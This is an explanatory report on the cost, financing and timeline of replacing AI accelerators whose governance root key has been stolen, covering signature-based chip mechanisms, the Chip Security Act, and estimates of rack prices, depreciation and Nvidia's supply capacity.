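# Replacing AI accelerators after a root key compromise: cost, financing and compliance

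## What does a compromised root key break, and why might the chips have to be replaced?

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs are another example. The largest AI developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. Some researchers and legislators see the chips as a good place to enforce rules on AI because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. Some of their proposals rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip, or attached to it, that report on its location or use, or restrict what it can do. These features depend on cryptographic keys, the most important of which is the root key. Anyone who stole it could impersonate the authority behind the mechanism on every chip that relies on that key. In the worst case, no software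 update could restore control, and owners would have to replace the chips.

No one has ever replaced AI accelerators because of a root key compromise. The cost of doing so, and who would pay it, depend first on when replacement would be necessary, since some key leaks have a far cheaper remedy.

### What the mechanisms would do

Location verification is the closest to practical use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the usual method. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most ½*tv* away. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km.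 Using several servers narrows the region. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a fast reply proves the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove it is far away, because the network may have caused the delay. Location verification is meant to counter smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

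Licensing goes further by using a meter on the chip to count some measure of work, such as clock cycles, against the amount a digital licence permits. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another licence. O'Gara and colleagues point to a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most elaborate design, in which thousands of tiny circuits spread across the accelerator each control a small but essential part of its work and need regular authorisation. Petrie chose expiring permission over an "off" command because no command can reliably reach a chip that is shielded and offline in an unknown place.

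Reporting on use is the most ambitious of the three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips sign certificates of what they computed, such as a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. A regulator or a rival state could then check a developer's claims without seeing the developer's secrets.

These reports depend on attestation, a chip's signed statement about its identity, software or state. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an accelerator should measure its software as it starts up and sign the measurements with a hardware-protected key. A remote party can then verify the signed measurements without trusting the host computer.

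### How a chip checks a signature

Public-key cryptography uses keys in pairs. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone may have the public key, which can only check signatures. When the chip receives a message *m* with a signature *s*, it uses the public key *P* to run a test V(*P*, *m*, *s*) and accepts the message only if the test succeeds. The message might be new firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's own functions), a licence, or a command to change a setting.

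The same test protects the chip at start-up, in a procedure called secure boot. A small piece of permanent code checks the signature on the first layer of firmware before running it, that layer checks the next, and so on. Chipmakers can use the root key to certify lower-level keys and do the daily signing with those, keeping the root key locked away. But every check still depends on *P*. No higher key signs *P*, so the chip relies on it only because it is stored in the chip.

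So *P* has to be hard to change. The owner has the chip in hand and is the person most likely to want the mechanism gone, and an owner who could replace *P* could write licences for himself. A designer can burn *P* into fuses, tiny elements that the factory can write once, or lay it down in read-only memory as part of the circuit pattern. Petrie prefers the circuit pattern, because fuses allow mistakes or tampering after manufacture. Both methods also prevent the authority from replacing *P*.

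A root key differs from the secret key inside each chip that signs attestations. If one chip's own key leaks, only that chip's statements become worthless. The root key's public half is on every chip in the fleet, meaning all the accelerators that depend on the same key, whoever owns them, while its secret half is not stored on any chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through such licences, treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority, without qualification. Today the key holder is normally the chip's vendor, which approves its own firmware, as Baker and colleagues note.

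A stolen key lets the thief issue approvals that the chips accept as valid, while the chips go on computing exactly as before. Petrie writes that a thief with the licence key can issue unlimited valid licences and bypass the off-switch completely. A thief with a root key that approves firmware could approve firmware that reports a false location or a false record of use. Honest reports would then lose their value, because outsiders could not tell them from forged ones. A credible suspicion of theft would do much of the same damage as proof. The owner would also be harmed, because secure boot would no longer keep hostile firmware off the machine, which matters a lot to a cloud company whose customers run confidential work there. But the authority would lose its whole mechanism for controlling and monitoring the chips, and an owner who disliked the mechanism may welcome that.

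### Three leaks and their repairs

If a thief takes only a lower-level key, such as the one that signs routine firmware releases, the root key is still secret. Its holder can certify a new signing key and send out an update that revokes the old one, and the chip can check this update against *P* as usual. The repair needs rollback protection, which prevents anyone from reinstalling an earlier version after the update. Otherwise an owner could go back to the old firmware, and the stolen key would work again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this protection as critical to any firmware-based rule. Owners may decline the update, but the authority can then demand a fresh attestation that names the new version and treat its absence as a refusal, provided the leaked key gives no control over the part of the chip that makes the attestation. All this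 costs about as much as an urgent software release, plus restarts.

A leak of the root key itself is more serious, but still repairable if the designers planned for it. They could put two public keys on the chip and keep the second private key unused in separate storage. After a theft, the authority would sign an order with the spare, and the chip would permanently disable the first key and rely on the second. None of the governance designs cited here sets out such a spare, so this is an inference from how signatures work. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that key revocation could move the power of approval from a distrusted vendor to a chosen verifier. The order to retire the first key must require the spare's signature, and the first key must not be able to retire the spare, or the thief could disable the spare before the authority uses it. The spare must also have escaped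 the original theft, which is doubtful if the same people kept both keys in the same building.

Without a spare key, the authority can still sign a correct repair with the root key, and the chip's check, V(*P*, *m*, *s*), will accept it. But the check will also accept the thief's order reversing the repair. Numbering the updates does not help, because both sides can choose a higher number. An order to stop accepting the root key would leave the chip with no key for checking its firmware, which amounts to scrapping it remotely. No remote repair can restore control, because the thief can pass the only test the chip applies to messages. Someone needs physical access to the hardware, and because nobody can rewrite data fixed in the silicon, the accelerator has to be replaced.

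The argument assumes a single root key whose public half is fixed in the chip's silicon, so design choices can reduce the problem. Petrie recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips. If ten keys covered 500,000 accelerators evenly, one theft would affect 50,000. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together, and having some of the circuits on each chip use other algorithms or no cryptography at all. The location of the fixed data also matters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate guarantee processor, which would check and enforce the rules from inside a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip. In principle, a technician could replace the processor and keep the accelerator, though an enclosure built to resist tampering by states would make that awkward.

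Petrie also lists the opposite accident, in which every copy of the licence key is destroyed. The authority's rules would remain, but it could no longer license anyone, so the chips would stop permanently as their allowances ran out. Keeping backups in several places guards against this, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

### How strong is the case for replacement?

The most direct published support for the view that the chips might have to be replaced comes from a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which draws on 18 expert interviews. They find that security flaws in hardware usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Some firmware flaws can be, but not those in firmware stored in read-only memory. They write that millions of AI chips with flawed security features could need replacing, and a footnote gives an illustrative cost of $120 billion. They are discussing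 flawed chips in general. A chip whose root key has been stolen may be working perfectly, but it presents the same problem because the key cannot be changed.

Without a major effort, Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws, though they allow that the existing ones might prove secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Leading AI chips also lack the dedicated security regions that the interviewed experts tended to recommend. This evidence concerns weaknesses in chips and doesn't show how often well-guarded signing keys leak, so estimating the probability of a leak would require other evidence.

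If the on-chip mechanism fails, an authority could also turn to other ways of monitoring the chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that inspectors could fit to existing installations: taps that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that compare power use with what the owner has declared. Staff interviews, protected whistleblowing and national intelligence need no new hardware. All these methods are less exact than the on-chip mechanism. The strongest taps would need redesigned networking parts, sensors could miss hidden computing that made up a small share of the total, and nobody knows how well interviews work against people who have agreed to lie. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* offers a check that uses a chip's physical fingerprint instead of vendor keys, but it verifies only location and works only if the machine's operator cooperates.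 A mixture of these methods might satisfy an authority that wanted rough assurance about large data centres. It would not be enough for one that needed to stop individual chips from running without permission, because monitoring cannot switch them off.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It can be hardware, firmware or software,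 but periodic on-site audits or inventories also qualify. Rehman objects that periodic visits give smugglers time to hide evidence, and that inspections should be random.

Congressional leaders have since attached the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3. The text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters report, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), said that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote the same week.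 The act was still a bill on that date, and the March wording may have changed.

Industry statements conflict on whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Opponents also object on security grounds, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could make chips and the systems that depend on them less secure.

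The Chip Security Act would not create the licensing regime in which a stolen key does the most harm. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill, also titled *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The clause does not stop chipmakers from building these features, though the Fund presents it as a ban on them.

No published account describes a government regime, in force in December 2026, that depends on a governance key fixed in silicon. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company will require some cloud customers abroad to use, is tracking software. A regime could still come to depend on keys in existing chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that manufacturers could add location checks through a firmware update, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that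 Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator on sale since 2022, already has security features that could support them. If Commerce chose that route, export enforcement would depend on the keys chipmakers already use to sign their firmware, and the chips' designers may never have planned for a spare key.

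## How much would the replacement hardware cost?

Replacing 500,000 accelerators of the kind Nvidia sold through 2025 and 2026 would cost about $39 billion at the prices small buyers were paying in the summer of 2026. The owners would lose less, because they would already have written off part of the cost of the old machines. Their loss would be about $24 billion if the machines were two years old. These figures exclude the computing that owners lose while they wait for new hardware, and they assume that Nvidia could make the same chips again with a new public key inside. The number of chips that depend on the stolen key could be far above or below 500,000, and the figures would rise or fall with it.

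### How many chips might share a key

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were not yet installed, so about 16 million were running if owners took three months to install their purchases, and about 12 million if they took six. Epoch AI estimates that total sales have grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Another year of roughly threefold growth would bring the total to about 60 million by the end of 2026.

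These numbers are rough. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the middle estimate. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI lowered its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after switching to Amazon's own disclosures. The Nvidia figures are firmer because Nvidia discloses more about its sales.

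Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of world capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

But the 71% overstates how concentrated the bill would be, because a thief who stole Nvidia's root key would gain no power over Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data notes that Nvidia has repeatedly said its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. In an all-Nvidia fleet, roughly half the cost would therefore fall on a handful of very rich companies and the rest on smaller buyers, including neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators.

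Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also uses "owner" loosely, assigning each chip to the company that controls it without applying a strict legal test. Outside investors may share ownership through a joint venture, and a company may have pledged its chips as security for a loan. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use. The same rack could therefore be a cloud company's asset, a lender's collateral and the hardware running an AI developer's models, so its sudden withdrawal would hurt all three.

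Three fleet sizes cover most of the plausible range. A fleet of 100,000 chips might be one very large cluster, or one production batch if the chipmaker had given each batch its own key. The reference case is 500,000 GB300-class chips, which use Nvidia's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) GPU. That is about one quarter's sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s (range 461,000 to 638,000) between July and September 2025. The reference fleet amounts to 1.26 million H100-equivalents, a little less than the 1.4 million that xAI was aiming for at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis.

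A single key could also cover a whole generation of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million from the following generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data compares these figures with its own model's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The largest case considered here is 4 million chips, Huang's figure for Hopper. At the mid-2025 sales rate, Blackwell would have passed that number in early 2026.

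### The $120 billion estimate

The only direct published estimate is the $120 billion in the footnote by Baker and colleagues, who multiplied 4 million H100s by $30,000 each. Their count comes from an estimate of all the data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, most of which were not H100s; Epoch AI puts H100 sales that year at about 890,000. However, 4 million does match the total for the Hopper generation. The $30,000 price is also reasonable. Huang has said that 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, and the revenue model in Epoch AI's sales data implies an average closer to $30,000.

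The sum covers only the chips, which can't run without servers. H100 servers are publicly listed at about $35,000 per GPU, which would raise the total to $140 billion. Baker and colleagues also leave out the network that connects the servers, the labour of removing and installing them, the disposal of the old ones and the value of the lost computing.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. It uses the price of new chips for old ones that have already delivered years of work. It also assumes that owners would buy H100s again, although Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, by Epoch AI's estimates. Owners would more likely buy newer chips, and fewer of them. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 1.6 million B300s would match 4 million H100s. Buying and installing them would cost about $125 billion at the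 rack prices given below. The $120 billion estimate is therefore fair for restoring that fleet's capacity, but only because its omissions happen to cancel out.

### What a rack costs

Nvidia sells most GB300-class chips in a rack called the GB300 NVL72. It holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in 18 compute trays, plus nine switch trays that let the GPUs work as a single machine. It needs liquid cooling and draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a conventional rack of business servers. Nvidia has never confirmed a list price.

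The best evidence on price is in Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), hosted on the website of Wing, a venture capital firm. Data Gravity examined recent purchase orders in August 2026 and found a price of just under $5.0 million per rack. The 72 GPU modules account for about $3.4 million of that, or $47,000 each. Getting a rack from the factory into service in an existing AI data centre brings the total to $5.68 million, including several hundred thousand dollars for network connections. The orders were small, and Data Gravity adjusted the figures slightly to protect the buyer's identity.

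Other reported prices for nominally the same product range from $3 million to $6.5 million. The lowest is HSBC's estimate of $3 million, which Epoch AI cites along with a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million. Morgan Stanley's analysts put the price for hyperscalers at about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware. The highest, $6 million to $6.5 million, comes from an unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

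Much of the spread probably comes from who is buying and what the price includes. Hyperscalers order thousands of racks and get discounts. The Tom's Hardware source said that many quotes are the manufacturer's price without a proper warranty, and that configurations differ. Timing also matters, because the lower estimates tend to be older and memory became much more expensive during 2026. For the reference case, the full range is $21 billion to $45 billion.

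The calculations below use $5.0 million per rack because it is the only figure based on actual orders. It is probably too high for a fleet with many hyperscaler-owned chips. If half the racks belonged to companies that could buy at $4 million, the hardware bill would fall from $35 billion to $31 billion. However, a sudden rush of compulsory orders could raise prices.

### The reference case

At 72 chips to a rack, 500,000 accelerators fill about 6,944 racks. The bill depends on how much of each rack the owner replaces.

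| What the owner buys | Price per 72 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU modules only | $3.4 million | $4.7 billion | $24 billion | $189 billion |
| Compute trays | $4.35 million | $6.0 billion | $30 billion | $242 billion |
| Whole GB300 racks | $5.0 million | $6.9 billion | $35 billion | $278 billion |
| GB300 racks, installed | $5.68 million | $7.9 billion | $39 billion | $316 billion |
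| Vera Rubin racks, one for one | $7.8 million | $10.8 billion | $54 billion | $433 billion |

The cheapest option assumes that technicians could take each GPU off its board and reuse everything around it. That would mean delicate work on half a million liquid-cooled parts, and Nvidia would have to sell the GPU modules separately. It would be more natural to replace whole compute trays, which hold four GPUs each. The trays make up about 87% of the rack's value, so replacing all 125,000 would cost about $30 billion, and the switches, frame and power equipment could be kept. This works only if the compromised key is not also fixed in the switch chips.

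Replacing whole racks would be simpler but would cost about $5 billion more. Installation would add roughly another $4 billion, though part of that is avoidable because some of the site's existing network connections would fit the new racks. A like-for-like swap would therefore realistically cost between $30 billion and $39 billion. The upper figure is safer for planning because none of these prices include removing, wiping and disposing of the old machines.

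For comparison, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. The reference case would cost about 4% of that, and replacing a whole generation of 4 million chips would cost nearly a third.

These are all prices to the buyer, and Nvidia's own costs are much lower. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, the B300's predecessor, costs about $6,400 to produce. The B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory, which adds about $1,500 at the estimate's price of $15 per gigabyte. At those costs, Nvidia could make 500,000 replacement GPUs for about $4 billion, compared with a selling price of $24 billion, though memory prices have risen since the estimate. The lower figure matters if Nvidia has to supply replacements for free. But while demand exceeds supply, each free replacement is a chip Nvidia can't sell, so its loss is closer to the full selling price.

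### What the owner can keep

The building, electrical supply and cooling plant do not depend on the stolen key, so they can be kept. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including construction and land. The reference fleet draws between 0.92 and 0.97 gigawatts, so the parts that can be kept would have cost about $13 billion. Using the full cost of new data centres would overstate the replacement cost by about that amount.

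The same source's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt provides a check on the rack prices. At that rate, the hardware for the reference fleet would cost about $28 billion, well below the $35 billion implied by the purchase orders. Hyperscaler discounts and the lower price of 2025 hardware probably explain most of the gap.

Central network switches and shared storage can stay too, and Data Gravity's installed price already excludes them. Reusing the rack itself saves little, because power shelves, cooling parts, steel, cabling and assembly make up less than 8% of a rack's price, or under $3 billion across the fleet. Nearly all of the price is for Nvidia's electronics, which contain the compromised key.

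### Buying the next generation instead

By the end of 2026, an owner replacing hardware would probably want Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which Nvidia began shipping in the second half of the year. Nvidia forecast $20 billion in Vera Rubin sales for its first quarter on sale (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). The new rack, like Blackwell's, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

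A Vera Rubin rack's price is as uncertain as the GB300's. The source in Tom's Hardware reported quotes of $5 million to $7 million. Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* attributes nearly $4 million of that to the GPUs and $2 million to memory. Mujtaba calls the total a bill of materials, which would normally mean the manufacturer's cost, but PC Gamer explains that it is what cloud companies pay. Bernstein, another bank, estimates $9.1 million. According to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, the bank expects the price of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027 and Nvidia to pass the increase on.

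Restoring the computing capacity of the 6,944 old racks would take about 1,984 Vera Rubin racks. At $7.8 million each, these would cost $15 billion, or $17 billion if installation adds the same $0.7 million per rack as for the GB300. A Vera Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts and performs 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack, according to Bernstein's figures as given by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese news report on the bank's analysis. The 1,984 new racks would therefore use less than half as much electricity as the old fleet. Replacing all 6,944 racks one for one would cost $54 billion and require about 1.5 gigawatts, some 60% more than the old fleet used, and most sites could not supply that much power.

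An owner could use the freed power for more racks. The old fleet's power supply could support about 4,300 racks, which would cost about $34 billion and more than double the computing capacity. Much of that spending would be ordinary business expansion, and a compensation scheme would have no obvious reason to pay for it.

The factor of 3.5 may be inaccurate because it compares peak ratings, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ a good deal from those. If the new rack did only twice as much useful work as the old one, restoring the fleet's capacity would take 3,472 racks and about $30 billion, including installation. Nvidia's own measurements, reported in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), show up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 when the racks run AI agents. Taken literally, this means about 145 new racks could do the work of all 6,944 old ones,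 for a little over $1 billion. That figure is a poor basis for planning because it is the vendor's best case and covers only running finished models on one kind of task, while a general-purpose cloud has to serve customers who train models and do many other things.

### What the owner would lose

An owner who pays $39 billion to replace a fleet gets new machines in return, so the loss is the value of the old machines, which would have kept working for several more years. There are three ways to measure that value, and they give broadly similar results for a two-year-old fleet.

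The simplest is book value, the purchase cost less the depreciation already charged in the owner's accounts. Under straight-line depreciation the charge is the same every year, so a machine that cost *C* and has an accounting life of *L* years is worth *C* × (1 − *t*/*L*) after *t* years. With a five-year life, 60% remains after two years. For the reference fleet at its installed cost, that is about $24 billion. (The price of the GPU modules alone also comes to $24 billion, but this is a coincidence.)

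Companies choose the period over which they depreciate AI servers. Microsoft, Google and Oracle use four to six years, Amazon four to five and CoreWeave six, according to Data Gravity. After two years, the hardware's book value would be $20 billion with a four-year life and $26 billion with a six-year life. A scheme that paid out book value would therefore give CoreWeave a third more than a company that bought identical racks on the same day but depreciated them over four years.

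Age affects book value more than accounting policy does. The reference fleet would have $32 billion of book value after one year and $8 billion after four. Nvidia began selling B300s in the spring of 2025, so none was two years old in December 2026. Chips from the third quarter of 2025 were about 15 months old by then, and three-quarters of their cost, about $29 billion, had not yet been depreciated. Hopper chips were older, with an average age of about two and a half years based on Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures. At that age, the owners would lose roughly half of Baker and colleagues' $120 billion, or $60 billion.

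Book value excludes the return that investors expect on their money. Epoch AI includes it in a model of a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB200 racks, the GB300's immediate predecessor. The model converts the purchase price into a level yearly charge that covers both wear and the cost of capital. For servers and networking, this charge is 24% of the price, which would be about $9.5 billion a year for the reference fleet. An owner who has to buy three years early bears three extra years of this charge, or $28 billion before discounting. In the same model, the whole data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

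A second measure is the machines' resale price. That price should depend on how much a buyer could earn with them, so rents are an indirect guide to it. Data Gravity calculates that the owner of a GB300 rack rented out 80% of the time has to charge $2.88 per GPU-hour to cover depreciation and about $318,000 a year in running costs. If rents stay at that level, a two-year-old rack will earn $3.4 million above running costs over its remaining three years, equal to its book value. It will earn $4.7 million if rents are 30% higher and $2.1 million if they are 30% lower. Across the reference fleet, that range is $15 billion to $33 billion before discounting.

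The chips' market value could plausibly be above or below their book value. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for computing. Data Gravity notes that rents fall with each new generation of chips, so a machine earns most of its money early in its life. Owners who surrendered chips in a shortage could reasonably object that book value underpaid them, though the same payment would be generous after a glut.

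These are values before the compromise. Afterwards, the resale price would depend on who could still lawfully use the chips. If every buyer had to obey the replacement order, the old racks would be worth little more than their spare parts.

The third measure is the cost of the same computing capacity on newer machines. With Vera Rubin, it is $17 billion to $30 billion, depending on how much faster the new racks actually are. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after two years the capacity that once cost $39 billion should cost about $23 billion, which is within that range.

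| Measure, for a two-year-old reference fleet | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value, with a life of four, five or six years | $20 billion | $24 billion | $26 billion |
| Earnings over three more years, with rents 30% below, at or 30% above break-even | $15 billion | $24 billion | $33 billion |
| Equal capacity on newer racks, at 3.5 times the speed, on the historical trend, or at twice the speed | $17 billion | $23 billion | $30 billion |

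The middle figures agree partly because the break-even rent assumes a five-year life. The match with the historical trend in chip prices is more informative, and suggests that five-year depreciation is a reasonable guide to how quickly this hardware loses value, at least in its first two or three years.

If Vera Rubin really offers 3.5 times the performance, though, the old racks are worth less than their value in the accounts. An owner who could restore the same capacity for $17 billion has lost less than $24 billion, not counting the interruption. The new racks would also last five years, while the old ones had only three left. But this reasoning holds only if the owner can buy the new racks. The $15 billion of hardware is three-quarters of the $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia expected to sell in its first quarter of shipments, and other customers had already ordered those.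 The cheaper racks don't remedy the loss for an owner who has to wait for them, and rising rents in 2026 suggest that many would have had to wait.

### Which assumptions matter most

The number of chips to be replaced affects the cost far more than anything else. Going from 100,000 to 4 million multiplies every total by 40, while price estimates differ by a much smaller factor. Giving each batch its own key, as Petrie recommends, would reduce the number of chips that need replacing.

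For a fleet of fixed size, the gross cost depends most on whether the owner replaces every chip or only restores the same computing capacity. With Vera Rubin hardware at $7.8 million a rack, one-for-one replacement costs 3.5 times as much as restoring equal capacity. Estimates also vary by a factor of about two depending on which reported GB300 price is used, and by less depending on the choice between modules and installed racks. The owner's loss depends most on the fleet's age. Book value at the end of the fourth year is a quarter of what it was at the end of the first, whereas using a six-year accounting life instead of a four-year one raises book value at two years by only a third.

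Age may help less than these examples suggest, because most of the world's AI chips are new. Total capacity roughly tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If a compromise affected a recent generation of chips, most of them would still have more than half their cost left to depreciate.

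## How fast could the fleet be replaced, and what would the lost computing cost?

Replacing the 500,000 chips in the reference case would take about six months if the factory could write a new public key into chips it was already making, or nearly a year if Nvidia had to change the circuit pattern. Owners who could keep their old racks running until new ones arrived would lose about a month of computing, worth around $3 billion at the rents of late November 2026. Shutting down the whole fleet on the first day would cost about $15 billion in lost computing.

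### From a new key to a working rack

Generating a new key takes minutes, but making sure the thief can't steal it the same way takes longer, because investigators have to find out how the first key leaked and the key holder may need new equipment or staff.

If a chip stores the public key in fuses, the factory usually programs them late, when it tests the chip. Any chip that hasn't reached that step, including those already on the production line, can take the new key without a redesign.

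Making the key part of the circuit pattern, as Petrie recommends, protects it better against tampering but slows recovery. Every chip in production would already carry the compromised key or soon would, so Nvidia would have to alter the design, order new masks (the templates that print circuits onto silicon wafers) and make new wafers. Designers could shorten the delay by putting the key in one of the upper wiring layers, which the factory prints last. The factory could then hold back part-finished wafers and complete them with the new mask.

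Nvidia changed a mask for its Blackwell GPU in 2024 to raise the share of chips that worked. It disclosed the change in August and planned to ramp up production in the quarter that began in late October. A bigger redesign, such as adding a spare key and the circuits to switch to it, could take a year or more.

| Stage | New key data only | New circuit pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the leak and secure a new key | 2–4 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
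| Change the design and make masks | none | 4–8 weeks |
| Make wafers | none for the first chips | 12–16 weeks |
| Package and test the chips | 2–6 weeks | 4–6 weeks |
| Build and ship the racks | 3–4 weeks | 3–4 weeks |
| Install them and return the cluster to service | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Total for the first racks | 11–22 weeks | 29–46 weeks |

Most of these durations are planning assumptions based on ordinary chip manufacturing, but the installation time has better support. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies needed about a month to get Vera Rubin working, compared with about two for Grace Blackwell. Replacing one GB300 rack with another should be easier still. According to Statementdog's transcript of Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, cloud companies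 moved smoothly from GB200 to GB300 racks because the two share the same architecture, software and physical footprint.

But a cluster may take longer to replace than a single rack. A company answering customers' queries can replace its racks a few at a time, while a large training run needs thousands of chips working together and may have to stop until most are back.

Replacement could be faster if Vera Rubin relies on a different root key, because factories would already be producing unaffected chips and the first stages would be unnecessary. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. At $7.8 million a rack, that is roughly 2,600 racks, more than the 1,984 needed to restore the reference fleet's capacity on peak ratings. Sites would still have to adapt their cooling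 and power connections to the denser racks.

### How much of Nvidia's output would it take?

On the August 2025 call, Nvidia said it was producing about 1,000 racks a week and expected that rate to rise. In April 2026, Nvidia's *What is the real cost of running AI at scale* (2026) said that hyperscalers were deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At that rate, replacing the reference fleet's 6,944 racks would take about seven weeks of supply.

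The true figure is probably closer to four weeks. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. If rack output had grown as fast since August 2025, it would be about 2,100 a week. This may be too high, because some of the revenue growth came from more expensive products and from networking. The April figure leads to a similar answer. Hyperscalers account for only 55% of data-centre revenue, so if they take 1,000 racks a week, all customers together take about 1,800.

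Comparing revenue with the price of the fleet gives much the same result. The replacement racks would cost $35 billion. Nvidia's own parts make up around $32 billion of that, which is just under four weeks of revenue for its data-centre business at about $8.3 billion a week. None of these methods counts racks directly, and Nvidia's latest results give no rack count.

Nvidia couldn't give all its output to replacements without stopping deliveries to other customers. If *N* is the number of racks needed, *R* the weekly output and *f* the share reserved for replacements, deliveries take *N*/(*fR*) weeks. If Nvidia made 2,000 racks a week and reserved a quarter of them, owners would receive 500 a week and replacing the reference fleet would take 14 weeks. A fleet of 100,000 chips would take less than three weeks. A fleet of 4 million would take more than two years, or 28 weeks if all output went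 to replacements.

### Why Nvidia can't just make more

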